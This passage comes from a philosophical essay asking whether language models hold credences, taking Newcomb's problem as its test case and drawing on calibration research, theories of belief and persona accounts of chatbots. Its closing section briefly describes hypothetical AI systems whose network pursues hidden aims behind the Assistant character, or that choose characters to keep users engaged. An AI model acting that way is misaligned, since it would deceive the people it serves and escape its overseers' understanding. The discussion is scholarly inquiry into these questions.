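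Wagner and Abend use the same distinction to explain why fine-tuned models often give their answers higher probabilities than the rate at which those answers are correct. Many researchers call this overconfidence, but Wagner and Abend call the comparison a category error. A model whose task is to answer correctly should concentrate its probability on its best guess, so its probabilities should not match its accuracy.

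They also distinguish how many people believe something from how likely it is to be true. In their example, based on a 2022 survey of American adults, 80% say that the Earth is round, 10% say that it is flat and 10% are not sure. A model that gave these answers with the same probabilities would have a credence of 0.11 in a flat Earth, according to the formula of Hofweber and colleagues. A model with access to the scientific evidence should be far more confident that the Earth is round. We notice the mistake because we know the shape of the Earth. A credence of 0.44 in one-boxing arises in the same way, but it looks reasonable because the question is open.

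Wagner and Abend also object that a model sampling answers in these proportions would, in about one conversation in ten, assert without qualification that the Earth is flat. They prefer a single answer that says what most people believe and mentions the minority. A chatbot could similarly answer the question about one-boxing by saying that most philosophers who take a side favour two boxes but many favour one. That would be accurate and often useful, but it only describes what philosophers believe, so someone who asked which choice is rational could fairly complain that the chatbot had not answered the question.

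### Asking for a number

Wagner and Abend recommend asking a model to state the probability of an event. They call this second-order prediction because the model's answer is itself a distribution over possible answers. Aiming for accuracy when guessing coin tosses can lead a model to say "heads" every time, which hides its uncertainty, whereas the most accurate stated probability reflects that uncertainty. Developers can also improve stated probabilities by rewarding good ones during ordinary fine-tuning.

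The conference abstract of *Express Your Doubts* calls stated probabilities "the only theoretically sound method", while the abstract of the May 2026 version says "a theoretically sound method". The weaker wording is better, since Wagner and Abend allow in the May version that developers could instead train a separate system to estimate probabilities. They also cite evidence that current models' stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated (claims given a 70% probability, for example, don't turn out true 70% of the time), though better calibrated than output probabilities.

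Having a model state a probability avoids confusing its best guess with its degree of confidence. But rewarding it for good probabilities about weather or medicine has the same problem as fine-tuning it on checked answers, because no cases with known answers could show whether the habit had carried over to Newcomb's problem.

The stated number is also text that the software samples at random, like the rest of its output. As Keeling and Street point out, a model that answers "40%" could have answered something else, so a single reply is poor evidence of its credence. A hundred replies clustered around 40% would be better evidence. But a pretrained model might produce the same cluster by predicting what a thoughtful philosopher would say if asked how confident she was. Keeling and Street quote a related warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be well calibrated "by simply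 imitating a calibrated individual". This leaves open whether a model's reports about itself can ever be more than imitation.

One should at least ask about the claim itself rather than about how many people believe it. "How likely is it that one-boxing is rational?" and "What percentage of philosophers think that one-boxing is rational?" can both be answered with a number between 0 and 100. A model that answers "44%" to both might be treating them as the same question, or it might have adopted the opinion share as its credence.

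### "Do you agree?" and "Would most people agree?"

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 35 models a similar pair of questions about 4,407 statements: whether they agreed with each statement and whether most people would. The statements ranged from plain facts, such as that plants cannot survive without light, to aphorisms. For comparison, 2,046 people each answered the same two questions about 50 of the statements.

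The researchers recorded each model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" and took the more likely one as its answer. A model's answers to the two questions differed about 10% of the time on average, mostly on aphorisms. For example, Claude 3 Opus disagreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree, as 12 of the 21 people who rated the statement did.

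So models can answer a question about a statement differently from a question about people's opinion of it. Anyone who shares most people's common sense should usually give the same answer to both questions, which is why the 90% match doesn't show that the models usually confuse them. The other 10% doesn't show that the models have opinions of their own, either. When Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the aphorism, it may have been predicting how one sceptical respondent would answer both questions. Nguyen and colleagues describe the models in this part of the study as playing the role of survey respondents.

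They then treated the same probabilities as the answers of an imaginary population. GPT-3.5 gave "yes" a probability of 0.95 when asked whether it agreed that experience is imperative to run a country, and 0.40 when asked whether most people would agree. If we read these numbers as one respondent's answers, the respondent agrees with the statement and thinks it is unpopular, which is sensible. If we read them as a population's answers, 95% of its members agree with the statement but only 40% expect most people to agree, so most of them are badly wrong about what others think. (Of the 22 real people who rated the statement, 86% agreed and 95% expected others to.) The two probabilities give us no reason to prefer either reading.

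Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the population reading depends on the assumption that a model's confidence in a statement roughly matches how often people endorse it, and that this assumption has no theoretical justification. Their results give it modest support. They scored each statement by how close a population was to unanimous about it and how well people in that population predicted the majority view. The best model's scores correlated at 0.43 with those of real people, compared with 0.60 between two random halves of the human sample. Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, which the researchers think is probably due to fine-tuning.

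### Two forecasts of the same group

We can also ask a model to state its forecast of how a group divides as a set of percentages, called a verbalised distribution. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares such distributions with output probabilities.

They too began with a biased coin. They told the model how likely the coin was to land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's probability for "H" should have matched the figure in the prompt but was often far off. When they asked for the percentages instead, or for a string of 30 flips, the model did much better. It evidently had the information but did not use it when producing a single flip.

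Meister and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked models to represent groups such as Democrats and Republicans on political questions and on which books they would read. They measured the share of probability that a model put on the wrong options. For GPT-4, this error was 0.229 with stated percentages and 0.550 with output probabilities. Giving every option the same probability would have produced an error of 0.363. Adjusting the temperature cut the error with output probabilities to 0.273, but the unadjusted probabilities that Keeling and Street's reply relies on were a poor guide even to public opinion for this fine-tuned model.

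*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) examined how often a model's output probabilities and its verbalised distribution disagree about the most popular answer. Liu, Kaneko and Chu asked three models to answer questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions, as a typical respondent from each place. On average, the two formats gave different likeliest answers on 37% of the questions.

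Neither format was clearly better at identifying the answer people most often chose. The verbalised distributions were closer to public opinion mainly because they were more spread out. On a scale where 0 means everyone gives the same answer and 1 means all answers are equally common, the human responses averaged 0.77. The verbalised distributions averaged between 0.83 and 0.87, depending on the model, and the output probabilities between 0.17 and 0.51.

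Liu and colleagues call a model's output probabilities its "behavior distribution" and its stated percentages its "knowledge distribution". Despite these names, both are forecasts of how a group of people would answer, and neither gives the model's own view. For Mongolia, they instructed the model in one prompt to simulate an answer from a typical Mongolian respondent, and in the other to express the distribution of such respondents' answers. The 37% is therefore a rate of disagreement between two forecasts of the same people.

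When the researchers left out the name of the group, the two formats disagreed on about 38% of the questions. But they still asked the model to simulate an answer in one format and to estimate "how humans may respond" in the other, so they weren't asking for the model's own view here either.

The same caution applies to Newcomb's problem. Suppose we ask a model to answer as a typical decision theorist, and it gives "one-boxing is irrational" a probability of 0.98. When we ask how decision theorists divide, it estimates that about three quarters of those who take a side favour two boxes. A typical decision theorist is a two-boxer, so 0.98 may be a good prediction of what that one person would say, while three quarters is a good estimate for the whole group. The mismatch therefore doesn't show that the model itself is confident in two-boxing.

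For people who want to simulate surveys, Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the output probabilities and the verbalised distribution. Across six models and three other sets of opinion questions, the average had the same most likely answer as the output probabilities 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the verbalised distribution alone. The error in matching human opinion rose from 28.8% to 33.8%. This may be a sensible compromise for simulation, but the average of two forecasts of a group's opinions is still a forecast of that group's opinions.

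### Predicting people one at a time

A model can also be good at predicting individuals and bad at predicting the group they belong to. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on tasks such as predicting people's moves in economic games and their answers to personality questionnaires. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked third at predicting individuals but ninth at matching the spread of responses across the population. Centaur-70B, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, ranked eighteenth at predicting individuals but second at matching the spread. The leading general-purpose models reproduced only 53% to 70% of the standard deviation in human responses, while Centaur-70B reproduced 93%.

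Wagner and Abend's distinction suggests one reason. Suppose a model has to predict, one by one, the views of 100 philosophers who take a side on Newcomb's problem, and knows nothing else about them. It will do best by predicting "two-boxer" every time. It will get roughly 56 right, but its predictions will make a divided profession look unanimous. The absence of one-boxers from those predictions wouldn't show that the model thinks one-boxing is irrational, or even that it thinks one-boxers are rare.

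Huang and colleagues treat acting on one's own behalf as a separate ability from imitating a person. They test it with a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the group's average wins. A player who expects the average to be 36 should pick about 24. Her forecast helps her choose, but she would probably lose if she submitted the forecast itself. The models played against records of human players, and the best won 17% of their games.

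In this game, unlike in Newcomb's problem, the rules determine which choice was best, so researchers can score a model's own choice separately from its forecast.

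## Whether the split itself could be a state of belief

Some belief-like attitudes, or doxastic states, are more complicated than a single credence. A person can be torn between two views without leaning a definite amount towards either, or rely on one view in some situations and its opposite in others. So even if no formula recovers a credence from a language model's outputs, the model's representation of a divided debate might itself be a more complicated doxastic state.

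Suppose a model has learned only how many authors favor one-boxing and how many favor two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, what arguments each camp gives, and how each answers objections. Does that give the model any attitude to the claim that two-boxing is rational?

### A middling credence

The simplest candidate is a credence of 0.56 in two-boxing, which matches the share of two-boxers among authors who take a side. We can test this by comparing a thinker who has weighed the arguments and reached that credence with a population in which 56% of authors have a credence of 0.99 in two-boxing and the other 44% have a credence of 0.01. The population's average credence, or linear pool, is 0.56 × 0.99 + 0.44 × 0.01, which is about 0.56. Someone who used that average to place a single bet would bet as the thinker does.

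The thinker's credence, like the average, may even be made up of extremes. Like Amy with her package in Lennertz's example, she might be sure that the arguments settle the question but not know which way, with 0.56 confidence that they settle it for two-boxing and 0.44 that they settle it for one-boxing. Written down, her state would then look just like the model's picture of the authors.

The likeness ends when new information arrives. Suppose someone publishes an argument against two-boxing and it survives scrutiny, which was a hundred times as likely if one-boxing is rational as if two-boxing is. By Bayes' theorem, the thinker's odds on two-boxing fall by a factor of 100, and her credence drops to 0.01. If every author updates the same way, the two-boxers' credences drop from 0.99 to 0.50 and the one-boxers' stay close to 0, so the average falls only to 0.28.

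Now suppose that, instead of the argument, a new survey appears and finds that 70% of authors are two-boxers. If the thinker believes that philosophers are no better than chance on this puzzle, her credence stays at 0.56. The model should raise its estimate of the average to 0.70.

| | At first | After the argument | After the survey instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinker's credence in two-boxing | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
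| Model's estimate of the average author's credence | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.70 |

The argument affects the two numbers differently because the weights of 0.56 and 0.44 mean different things. The one-boxers thought the argument about fifty times as likely to survive scrutiny as the two-boxers did. A thinker who treated the camps' opinions as rival hypotheses about where the evidence leads would therefore cut the weight of the two-boxers' opinion from 0.56 to about 0.02, which would bring her credence to 0.01. For the model, though, the weights are shares of a population, and an argument that surprises two-boxers doesn't make them less numerous. It may change their minds, but the fall to 0.28 already accounts for that. If the model is forecasting essays from before the argument appeared, its forecast shouldn't change.

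### A committee in one head

A single number may be the wrong way to describe an undecided thinker. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. Many philosophers think that such thin evidence can't justify any exact confidence, such as 0.44 or 0.78, that the next object will be toothpaste. They instead represent the thinker's opinion with a set of probability functions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains.

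James Joyce, who credits the idea to Elga, describes this set as a committee in the thinker's head. In *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, Carr (2019) says the committee decides by unanimous vote. If every member gives a probability above 0.5 to the claim that one-boxing is rational, the thinker is more confident than not that it is. If some members are above 0.5 and others below, she has no settled leaning.

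A model that represents both camps seems to contain such a committee already, with members whose credences range from 0.01 to 0.99. Isaac Levi gave this comparison some support. He argued that a set of probabilities represents a divided group better than an average does, and that one person can be in conflict in the same way as a group. But even if a set of opinions can represent either a conflicted person or a divided population, the two need not be in the same state.

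One difference is that a set of opinions doesn't include how many people hold each one. A population of 99 two-boxers and one one-boxer would produce the same committee as a population split 56 to 44, but a model needs those proportions to forecast well. We could add them by giving each member of the committee a weight, but the weights produce an average, which is 0.56 for the 56-44 split. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if this average guides decisions, the opinion is no longer really imprecise. Carr adds that the weights would most naturally be the thinker's own credences about which opinion her evidence supports, whereas the model's weights are the proportions of authors who hold each opinion.

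The members of Joyce's committee also share one body of evidence. Joyce describes them as the probability functions that the thinker takes to be "compatible with her total evidence" (quoted in Carr), and when the thinker learns something, every member updates on it. Authors don't share their evidence in this way, since an essay from 1985 reflects what its author had read by then. The population of authors also includes people who have simply miscalculated, whose opinions don't belong on the committee.

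Shared evidence can bring a committee to agreement. If its members' credences that two-boxing is rational range from 0.01 to 0.99, the argument against two-boxing moves them all to between 0.0001 and just under 0.50, so they all now think one-boxing is more likely to be rational. But if their credences cover the entire range from 0 to 1, including both ends, the argument leaves that range unchanged. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia, and some conclude that such a committee is never a legitimate state of belief. A thinker who wants to learn should therefore leave out members who are completely certain, but a model has to include every dogmatist who publishes in order to forecast well.

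A divided committee also creates a practical problem for the thinker that a divided population doesn't create for anyone. *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) uses this problem in its case against imprecise credences. Suppose someone with no idea how a coin is biased is offered two bets, one after the other. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Her committee is divided about each bet, so she may refuse both, although accepting both would guarantee her $5. Elga argued that no decision rule for imprecise credences forbids this. Critics found a rule that does, as Elga later acknowledged, and others deny that refusing both bets is always irrational.

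Whoever is right about that, the puzzle arises only because one person faces both bets. If one gambler who is sure of heads refuses the first bet and another who is sure of tails refuses the second, neither has acted oddly. A thinker with a divided committee has to decide what to do in front of the boxes, but a model that represents a divided profession does not. When the model continues an essay, the software draws a continuation at random and the text goes on in one author's voice, which is more like choosing a committee member by lottery than holding a vote.

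The committee is controversial even as an account of people. Carr asks why the evidence from the stranger's bag should require a range from 0.2 to 0.8 rather than 0.2 to 0.80001, and argues that precise credences, combined with uncertainty about which credences are rational, can do everything imprecise ones were meant to do. We also can't say instead that the model suspends judgement, because most accounts of suspended judgement require more than the absence of belief and disbelief.

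### Fragments of one believer

David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. In *Logic for Equivocators*, Lewis explained that such a body of beliefs is fragmented, so that it "appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another".

Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how this might have shown in Lewis's behaviour. Asked which way is north, Lewis points at right angles to the street when he is on Nassau Street, but along the track when he is on the train. A consistent map of the town can explain either answer but not both. Attributing a single inconsistent map to Lewis wouldn't help, because he never behaves as if Princeton were geometrically impossible. Borrowing an image from Seth Yalcin, Egan compares belief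 to an atlas from which a person selects different maps to guide their actions.

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) represent such a person with an "access table", which lists the information available to her in each kind of situation. Their character Jack can immediately say which apartment Beatrice Ogden lives in, but he can't answer when asked who lives in apartment 23-H. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, each situation has its own credence function, and the whole family of functions represents a single state of mind.

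A table like this is easy to draw up for a language model. The credence in two-boxing is 0.99 when the prompt names Lewis and 0.01 when it names a committed one-boxer. Elga and Rayo want their tables to apply to creatures with radically different mental architectures, so the model's unusual construction is no objection. A single agent can also express different fragments at the same time, as a model might when it writes a dialogue in which both camps speak. Egan adapts an example from Robert Stalnaker about a chess player, Ron, who plays expertly while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. Ron's play expresses one fragment while his advice expresses another.

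But we need fragments only when one consistent set of beliefs can't explain what someone does. A novelist who writes a speech for two-boxing and another for one-boxing can do so with the consistent beliefs that one character is a two-boxer and the other a one-boxer. Information about authors explains the model's two essays in the same way. Lewis would have had to give up at least one of his three beliefs about Princeton if he had considered them together, but a model whose prompt contains essays from both camps doesn't have to give up anything, because it can be right about both authors.

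The purposes of the maps support the same conclusion. Elga and Rayo predict a person's actions by combining the information available to her with her desires. Each of Lewis's maps helped him get where he wanted to go. If a model writes as a two-boxer in one essay and a one-boxer in the next, its aim in both, if it has one, is to write what the named author would write. To do that, it doesn't need to treat two-boxing as rational for the first essay and irrational for the second.

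A model could still be fragmented. If it answered correctly when asked which choice Lewis defended but could never produce his name when asked for a famous two-boxer, it would resemble Jack, and its information about authors would be fragmented. The case for fragmented beliefs about rational choice would be better if a model played for its own reward and took one box under one description of the problem and two under another, with nothing in the prompt to suggest an author. Even then, it might have learned that people who use the first description tend to be one-boxers. In any case, it would be doing more than representing two camps.

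Positing too many fragments can also leave a subject's behaviour unexplained. Elga and Rayo ask for situations that are fine-grained enough to account for most of what the subject does but coarse enough to reveal a pattern. A model can imitate thousands of authors, so two fragments would be too few to account for its essays, but with one fragment per author we could fit any output. Egan thinks there should be some pattern of behaviour that would lead us to deny that beliefs were driving it, and it is hard to see what that pattern could be if the model has a fragment for every author.

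One could use a weaker notion of belief. *The Fragmentation of Belief* (Bendaña and Mandelbaum 2021) is about how human minds store information, and it invites readers who reserve the word "belief" for states that meet a higher standard to read "information" instead. A language model certainly stores information about both camps, perhaps in separate pieces. But a library does too, and that doesn't make the library undecided about Newcomb's problem. Prompts that name different authors therefore seem to retrieve information about what many people believe, rather than separate parts of the model's own beliefs.

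### Supposing that two-boxing is rational

People often reason from views they don't hold. A one-boxer teaching a class may suppose for an hour that two-boxing is rational and work out what follows, without becoming any less convinced of one-boxing. Supposition is a much more natural description than belief of a model that writes as Lewis and then as his opponents, because suppositions made on different occasions don't need to be consistent.

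The nearest detailed account is of acceptance. Lennertz uses acceptance to explain Amy's attitude to the 50% figure and, following Michael Bratman, contrasts it with belief. Beliefs aim at truth, should fit together, don't normally vary with the task at hand, and aren't under people's direct control. People can, however, choose to accept different things in different situations, including for practical reasons. For example, Amy has a friend who will give her good advice about her package only if she accepts, for the length of their conversation, that a demon has cursed it. It would be reasonable for her to accept this but not to believe it.

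Lennertz's account also allows someone to settle on a middle figure that she knows is wrong. Zelda is working out the restaurant tip for a table of five. Her complicated rules give $45 on some attempts and $55 on others. Her parking meter is about to run out, so she accepts a tip of $50 and asks everyone for $10, though she still thinks the right tip is either $45 or $55. Similarly, someone could accept 0.56 as the probability that two-boxing is rational, even though she thinks the arguments settle the question.

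Lennertz leaves open whether accepting a probability is one way of having a credence. If it is, she has a credence of 0.56. If only believing a probability counts, she merely acts as though she had one. Neither answer gives a credence to the model described here. Zelda uses her figure for the tip, $50, to decide what everyone should pay, whereas the model uses its figure for authors, 0.56, to predict what they will write. Lennertz's question would arise only if the model used 0.56 as the probability that two-boxing is rational when working out what to do or conclude.

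Whether a model can suppose anything is also debatable. On one view, whether a state is a supposition depends only on what it does. If it makes the consequences of two-boxing available throughout an essay and stops when the essay ends, it is a supposition. A capable model probably has states like that. On Lennertz's account, however, acceptance aims at progress in an inquiry, and it isn't clear that a model continuing a stranger's essay is inquiring into anything. Bratman also treats acceptance as an adjustment to a background of beliefs, so a system with no beliefs would have nothing to adjust. A model could still suppose that two-boxing is rational without a prior view on that question, as long as it had beliefs about other things, such as arithmetic.

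I find the first view more plausible, but it doesn't help much here. The teacher can suppose that two-boxing is rational whatever her credence in it. If her students heard only that hour of the class, they couldn't tell whether she was a one-boxer, a two-boxer or someone who had never made up her mind. Similarly, a model's ability to reason from each camp's assumptions is weak evidence of which camp, if either, it agrees with.

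### A belief about authors

The least disputed candidate is the belief that about 56% of authors who take a side defend two-boxing, and perhaps also that Lewis does and others don't. This fits everything the model does with its picture of the debate. The model should change its estimate when a survey finds more two-boxers than expected, and should respond to a new argument only as much as authors will. We don't need to treat the model as a divided committee or a set of conflicting fragments, because these claims about authors can all be true together.

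Some philosophers would deny that the model has even this belief. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a purely pretrained model's states should be judged by their fit to data, not by their truth. But this argument is most persuasive where fit and truth can differ, as when most authors are wrong about which choice is rational. It is less persuasive when the claim is about the data. If a state represents 56% of the relevant training essays as defending two-boxing, the fact that would make it true would also make it useful for predicting those essays. Strictly, though, this would be a belief about published essays, not about what philosophers in general think.

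## Whose credence it would be, and the first-person standpoint

A model that has beliefs about authors could also have beliefs about itself as an author. Suppose a chatbot called Vera has written thousands of essays on Newcomb's problem, and 80% of them defend one-boxing. Its developers show the model behind Vera a summary of this record and ask what Vera's next essay will say. The model should answer that there is an 80% chance the essay will defend one-boxing, and it can work this out just as it would for David Lewis or any other author. A person who says she is 80% confident that one-boxing is rational has normally reached that figure differently.

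### Looking at the boxes

In 1982, the philosopher Gareth Evans described how people usually answer questions about their own beliefs. If someone asked him whether he thought there would be a third world war, he would attend to "precisely the same outward phenomena" as if they had asked whether there would be one (quoted in Alex Byrne's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*). He would think about armies and treaties, not about himself. Philosophers call belief transparent because people answer the question "Do I believe it?" by considering the question "Is it true?" Someone asked whether she believes that one-boxing is rational will think about the predictor and the money rather than check what she wrote in her old essays.

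Byrne thinks people who do this infer that they believe there will be a war from the premise that there will be one. A person who uses this premise already takes it to be true, so her conclusion is correct, even though the inference looks terrible because wars can happen without anyone expecting them. *Seeing Through Ourselves* (Blog of the APA, 2025) says it is a point in favour of Evans's account that beliefs about oneself formed in this way are very likely to be knowledge.

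In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, Moran (2004) explains transparency by distinguishing two kinds of question about one's own mind. A person answers a theoretical question, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", by discovering a state she is already in. She answers a deliberative question, such as "What do I think about the chances of getting there on time?", by making up her mind. Moran calls an answer an avowal if she reaches it by considering the subject matter of the belief. She can avow a belief without gathering evidence about herself because weighing the reasons settles what she believes. She also takes responsibility for the belief, so others can ask her to defend it.

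An 80% forecast that Vera's next essay will defend one-boxing answers a theoretical question. It is accurate if about 80% of such essays defend one-boxing, whatever the cause. As with a forecast about any other author, a new argument should change it only as much as the argument would change Vera's essays. A person who has avowed a credence of 0.8 has to answer the argument herself.

Moran uses an example from Jean-Paul Sartre to show how the two standpoints can conflict. A gambler has resolved to quit, but he can predict from his record that he will gamble again. He would be fooling himself if he ignored that record. But if he treats the prediction as the answer to whether he will gamble, he is observing himself instead of deciding what to do.

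The two standpoints are easy to confuse when a language model writes the essay itself, because its predictive distribution then both forecasts the essay and determines what gets written. If the software samples from the unadjusted probabilities, the probability of a one-boxing essay is also the rate at which the model will write one. A model that gives one-boxing 0.8 will defend it in about 80% of its essays, and one that gives it 0.3 will defend it in about 30%, so both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A more extreme forecast would have a lower log loss, but 0.99 for one-boxing and 0.99 for two-boxing would do equally well. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to favor either position. A person in this situation would have to stop asking what she was going to write and think about the boxes. A pretrained model doesn't have to, because training on other people's essays has already fixed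 its probabilities.

G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert, or even think, "It is raining, but I don't believe it." Yet the sentence could be true, since people are often unaware of the weather. Moran treats Moore's paradox as a case in which ascribing a belief to oneself is separate from endorsing it. "I believe that one-boxing is rational, but it isn't" is absurd in the same way. But "My next essay will probably defend one-boxing, but one-boxing isn't rational" makes sense, for example when a ghostwriter says it. So even a confident prediction about one's own next essay does not commit the speaker to the view the essay defends.

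This contrast helps to interpret a statement, but it would make a poor experiment. Authors rarely write sentences like Moore's, so a model that predicts text well will avoid them whether or not it believes anything.

### Learning one's beliefs from the record

One might object that people often learn what they believe by observing themselves. Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, criticises the claim that transparency explains our special access to our beliefs. Gertler describes a person who remembers sincerely telling a friend that morning that she feared the world was on the verge of war, and infers from this that she believes a war is coming. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, cite Peter Carruthers's more radical view that people learn about their own attitudes through the same inferences they use on others, and a 1977 review by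 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson as evidence that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour. If people can infer their beliefs from what they have said, perhaps a model can infer from Vera's essays that it believes in one-boxing.

Moran accepts that people sometimes have to answer questions about their own attitudes in this way. But how someone finds out about a belief is separate from whether she has it. Gertler's speaker can learn about her belief from her remark because the remark was sincere, meaning it expressed a belief she already had. Inferring a belief from Vera's essays likewise requires that the essays were sincere. If the model wrote them by predicting what a chatbot would say, they are evidence of a writing habit. Similarly, an actor who has often played a one-boxer can predict his lines for tomorrow without learning what he himself thinks about Newcomb's problem.

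A discovered belief also remains open to challenge. Suppose a philosopher rereads her diaries and realises that she has been a one-boxer for years. She can then ask whether one-boxing is rational, and if she decides it isn't, she has to give up the old belief or admit that she is in conflict with herself. Her two attitudes compete because both are about which choice is rational. By contrast, a system could forecast that 80% of Vera's essays will defend one-boxing and conclude that two-boxing is rational, and it wouldn't have to revise either one.

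The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* describes views that connect having a belief and ascribing it to oneself even more closely. On these views, taking oneself to believe something can be what makes one believe it, so a model that took itself to be a one-boxer might thereby be one. But taking oneself to believe something would have to involve more than predicting that one will say it. Otherwise, the gambler could give up his resolution just by predicting that he will break it.

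Gertler also points out that considering whether something is true may create a new belief instead of revealing an old one. This is a serious possibility for chatbots that reason at length before they answer. A question about the boxes may prompt pages of reasoning that end in favour of one-boxing, though nothing in the model favoured it beforehand. The conclusion might be a real credence, but it would be wrong to report it as what the model had thought all along, and it might not last beyond the conversation.

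### Knowing which author one is

A person can know a lot about someone without realising that she is that person. The philosopher John Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker each time he went round the aisle, and eventually he realised that he was the shopper. He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he fixed his own sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

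Perry argues that no name or description can replace "I" in this explanation. The belief that John Perry was making a mess would explain why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry, and we need "he himself" or "I" again to state that second belief. Similarly, he argues that two lost campers who trust the same guidebook could agree about every sentence in it and still disagree about where they are.

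Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, responded to beliefs of this kind with a new theory of belief. Turner (2009), in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, explains that on Lewis's theory, to believe something is to stand in a relation to a property, not to a proposition. On this theory, Perry came to ascribe to himself the property of making a mess. Turner's own example is a man who doesn't realise he is looking in a mirror. He sees someone with an ink spot on his collar and says "His collar is stained", without thinking that his own is.

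Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2013 that "I" isn't special and that the topic is an illusion. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, still holds that some indexicals are essential in the sense he intended, and *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* calls his reply to Cappelen and Dever "devastating". Both sides can accept that Perry knew something about the shopper that he couldn't yet use.

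A model could be in Perry's position. It might forecast Vera's next essay accurately without representing itself as the one about to write it. Adding "You are Vera" to the prompt would supply the missing information and could change what the model writes. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model answered in German when the researchers told it to respond as Pangolin. A model that had read that Vera is a one-boxer might similarly defend one-boxing once told that it was Vera.

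In that case, the model would have switched from a forecast about Vera to one about itself without considering any argument about the boxes. The gambler's prediction is also about himself, and he is aware of that.

A thinker can have a credence that one-boxing is rational without thinking about herself. "One-boxing is rational" doesn't contain the word "I", and young children presumably believe many things before they can think about their own beliefs. A thinker needs a belief about herself when she is standing in front of the boxes and has to conclude that *she* should take one. So a system could have a credence about one-boxing without knowing which system it is, and the reverse is also possible.

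### Network, conversation or character

Suppose a chatbot does weigh the arguments and favours one-boxing. The credence might belong to the network, whose weights can serve many conversations at once. It might belong to the particular conversation, or to the character whose words the network is producing.

The pseudonymous writer janus popularised one answer in the 2022 essay "Simulators". On this account, the network is a simulator, and the people and characters in its text are simulacra, the things it simulates. A one-boxing character's view is then not the network's view, because the network would produce a two-boxer just as readily from a different prompt. It is no more committed to either view than the laws of physics are to the opinions of the people they govern.

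Murray Shanahan and co-authors gave a similar account in 2023, in which a chatbot plays a role. In later work, Shanahan considers agents that play "not a single, fixed character, but a whole distribution of characters" at once. For example, the first page of an essay might suit a one-boxer or a two-boxer equally well. If a user generates the second page several times, some versions will defend taking one box and others taking both. Asking which view the author really holds at the end of the first page would be a mistake, because the text is compatible with several authors. Even when the second page defends one-boxing, the role-play account gives no reason to treat that view as the system's own. The role can still have real effects, since a system that plays a one-boxer while operating someone's bank account may turn down the extra $1,000.

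David Chalmers, who ran the surveys of philosophers with David Bourget, thinks users are talking to something more definite. The abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes it as a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. It is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than the abstract model or a piece of hardware. A second abstract draws a comparison with the television series *Severance*, whose office workers have separate memories of work and home (Chalmers).

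On this account, a chatbot that reasons its way to one-boxing and sticks to it for the rest of a conversation could have a quasi-belief that one-boxing is rational. The quasi-belief would belong to that conversation. The same network could be running another conversation whose quasi-agent favours two boxes, and neither quasi-agent would be contradicting itself, just as an office worker in *Severance* could be a one-boxer at work and a two-boxer at home. If a user only asks for a speech by an imaginary one-boxer, the speaker's view presumably isn't the quasi-agent's, and the quasi-agent would just have a quasi-belief about what such a speaker would say.

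The blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) criticizes Chalmers for concentrating on the mechanics of interactions with LLMs and leaving out phenomenology, or what experience is like for the one who has it. This is a serious omission in an account of minds, but it matters less for credences if a system can have them without having experiences, which some philosophers would deny.

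Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, defend an account closer to janus's. On their persona selection model, a network learns to simulate characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs to the network, but sensible to attribute them to its characters. In one of their examples, a model writes a story in which David secretly wants the job that his ex-colleague Linda is applying for. We can discuss what David wants without supposing that the network wants a job, and if David were also a one-boxer, that view would belong only to him.

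The Assistant is a more important character because it speaks and acts for the product across most conversations. If the Assistant is a one-boxer, people who use the product will get a one-boxer's advice. Whether this makes one-boxing the system's view depends on whether anything besides the Assistant has aims, and Marks and colleagues set out a range of possibilities:

- On the "operating system" view, the network runs the simulation and has no aims of its own. The Assistant's view is then the only candidate for the system's view.
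- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network plays the Assistant for reasons of its own. The Assistant could sincerely defend one-boxing while the network was disposed to do something else.
- On the "router" view, further training creates a simple mechanism that selects characters to serve some goal, such as keeping users interested. It might give one-boxers a one-boxing Assistant and two-boxers a two-boxing one, and neither Assistant's view would be the system's.

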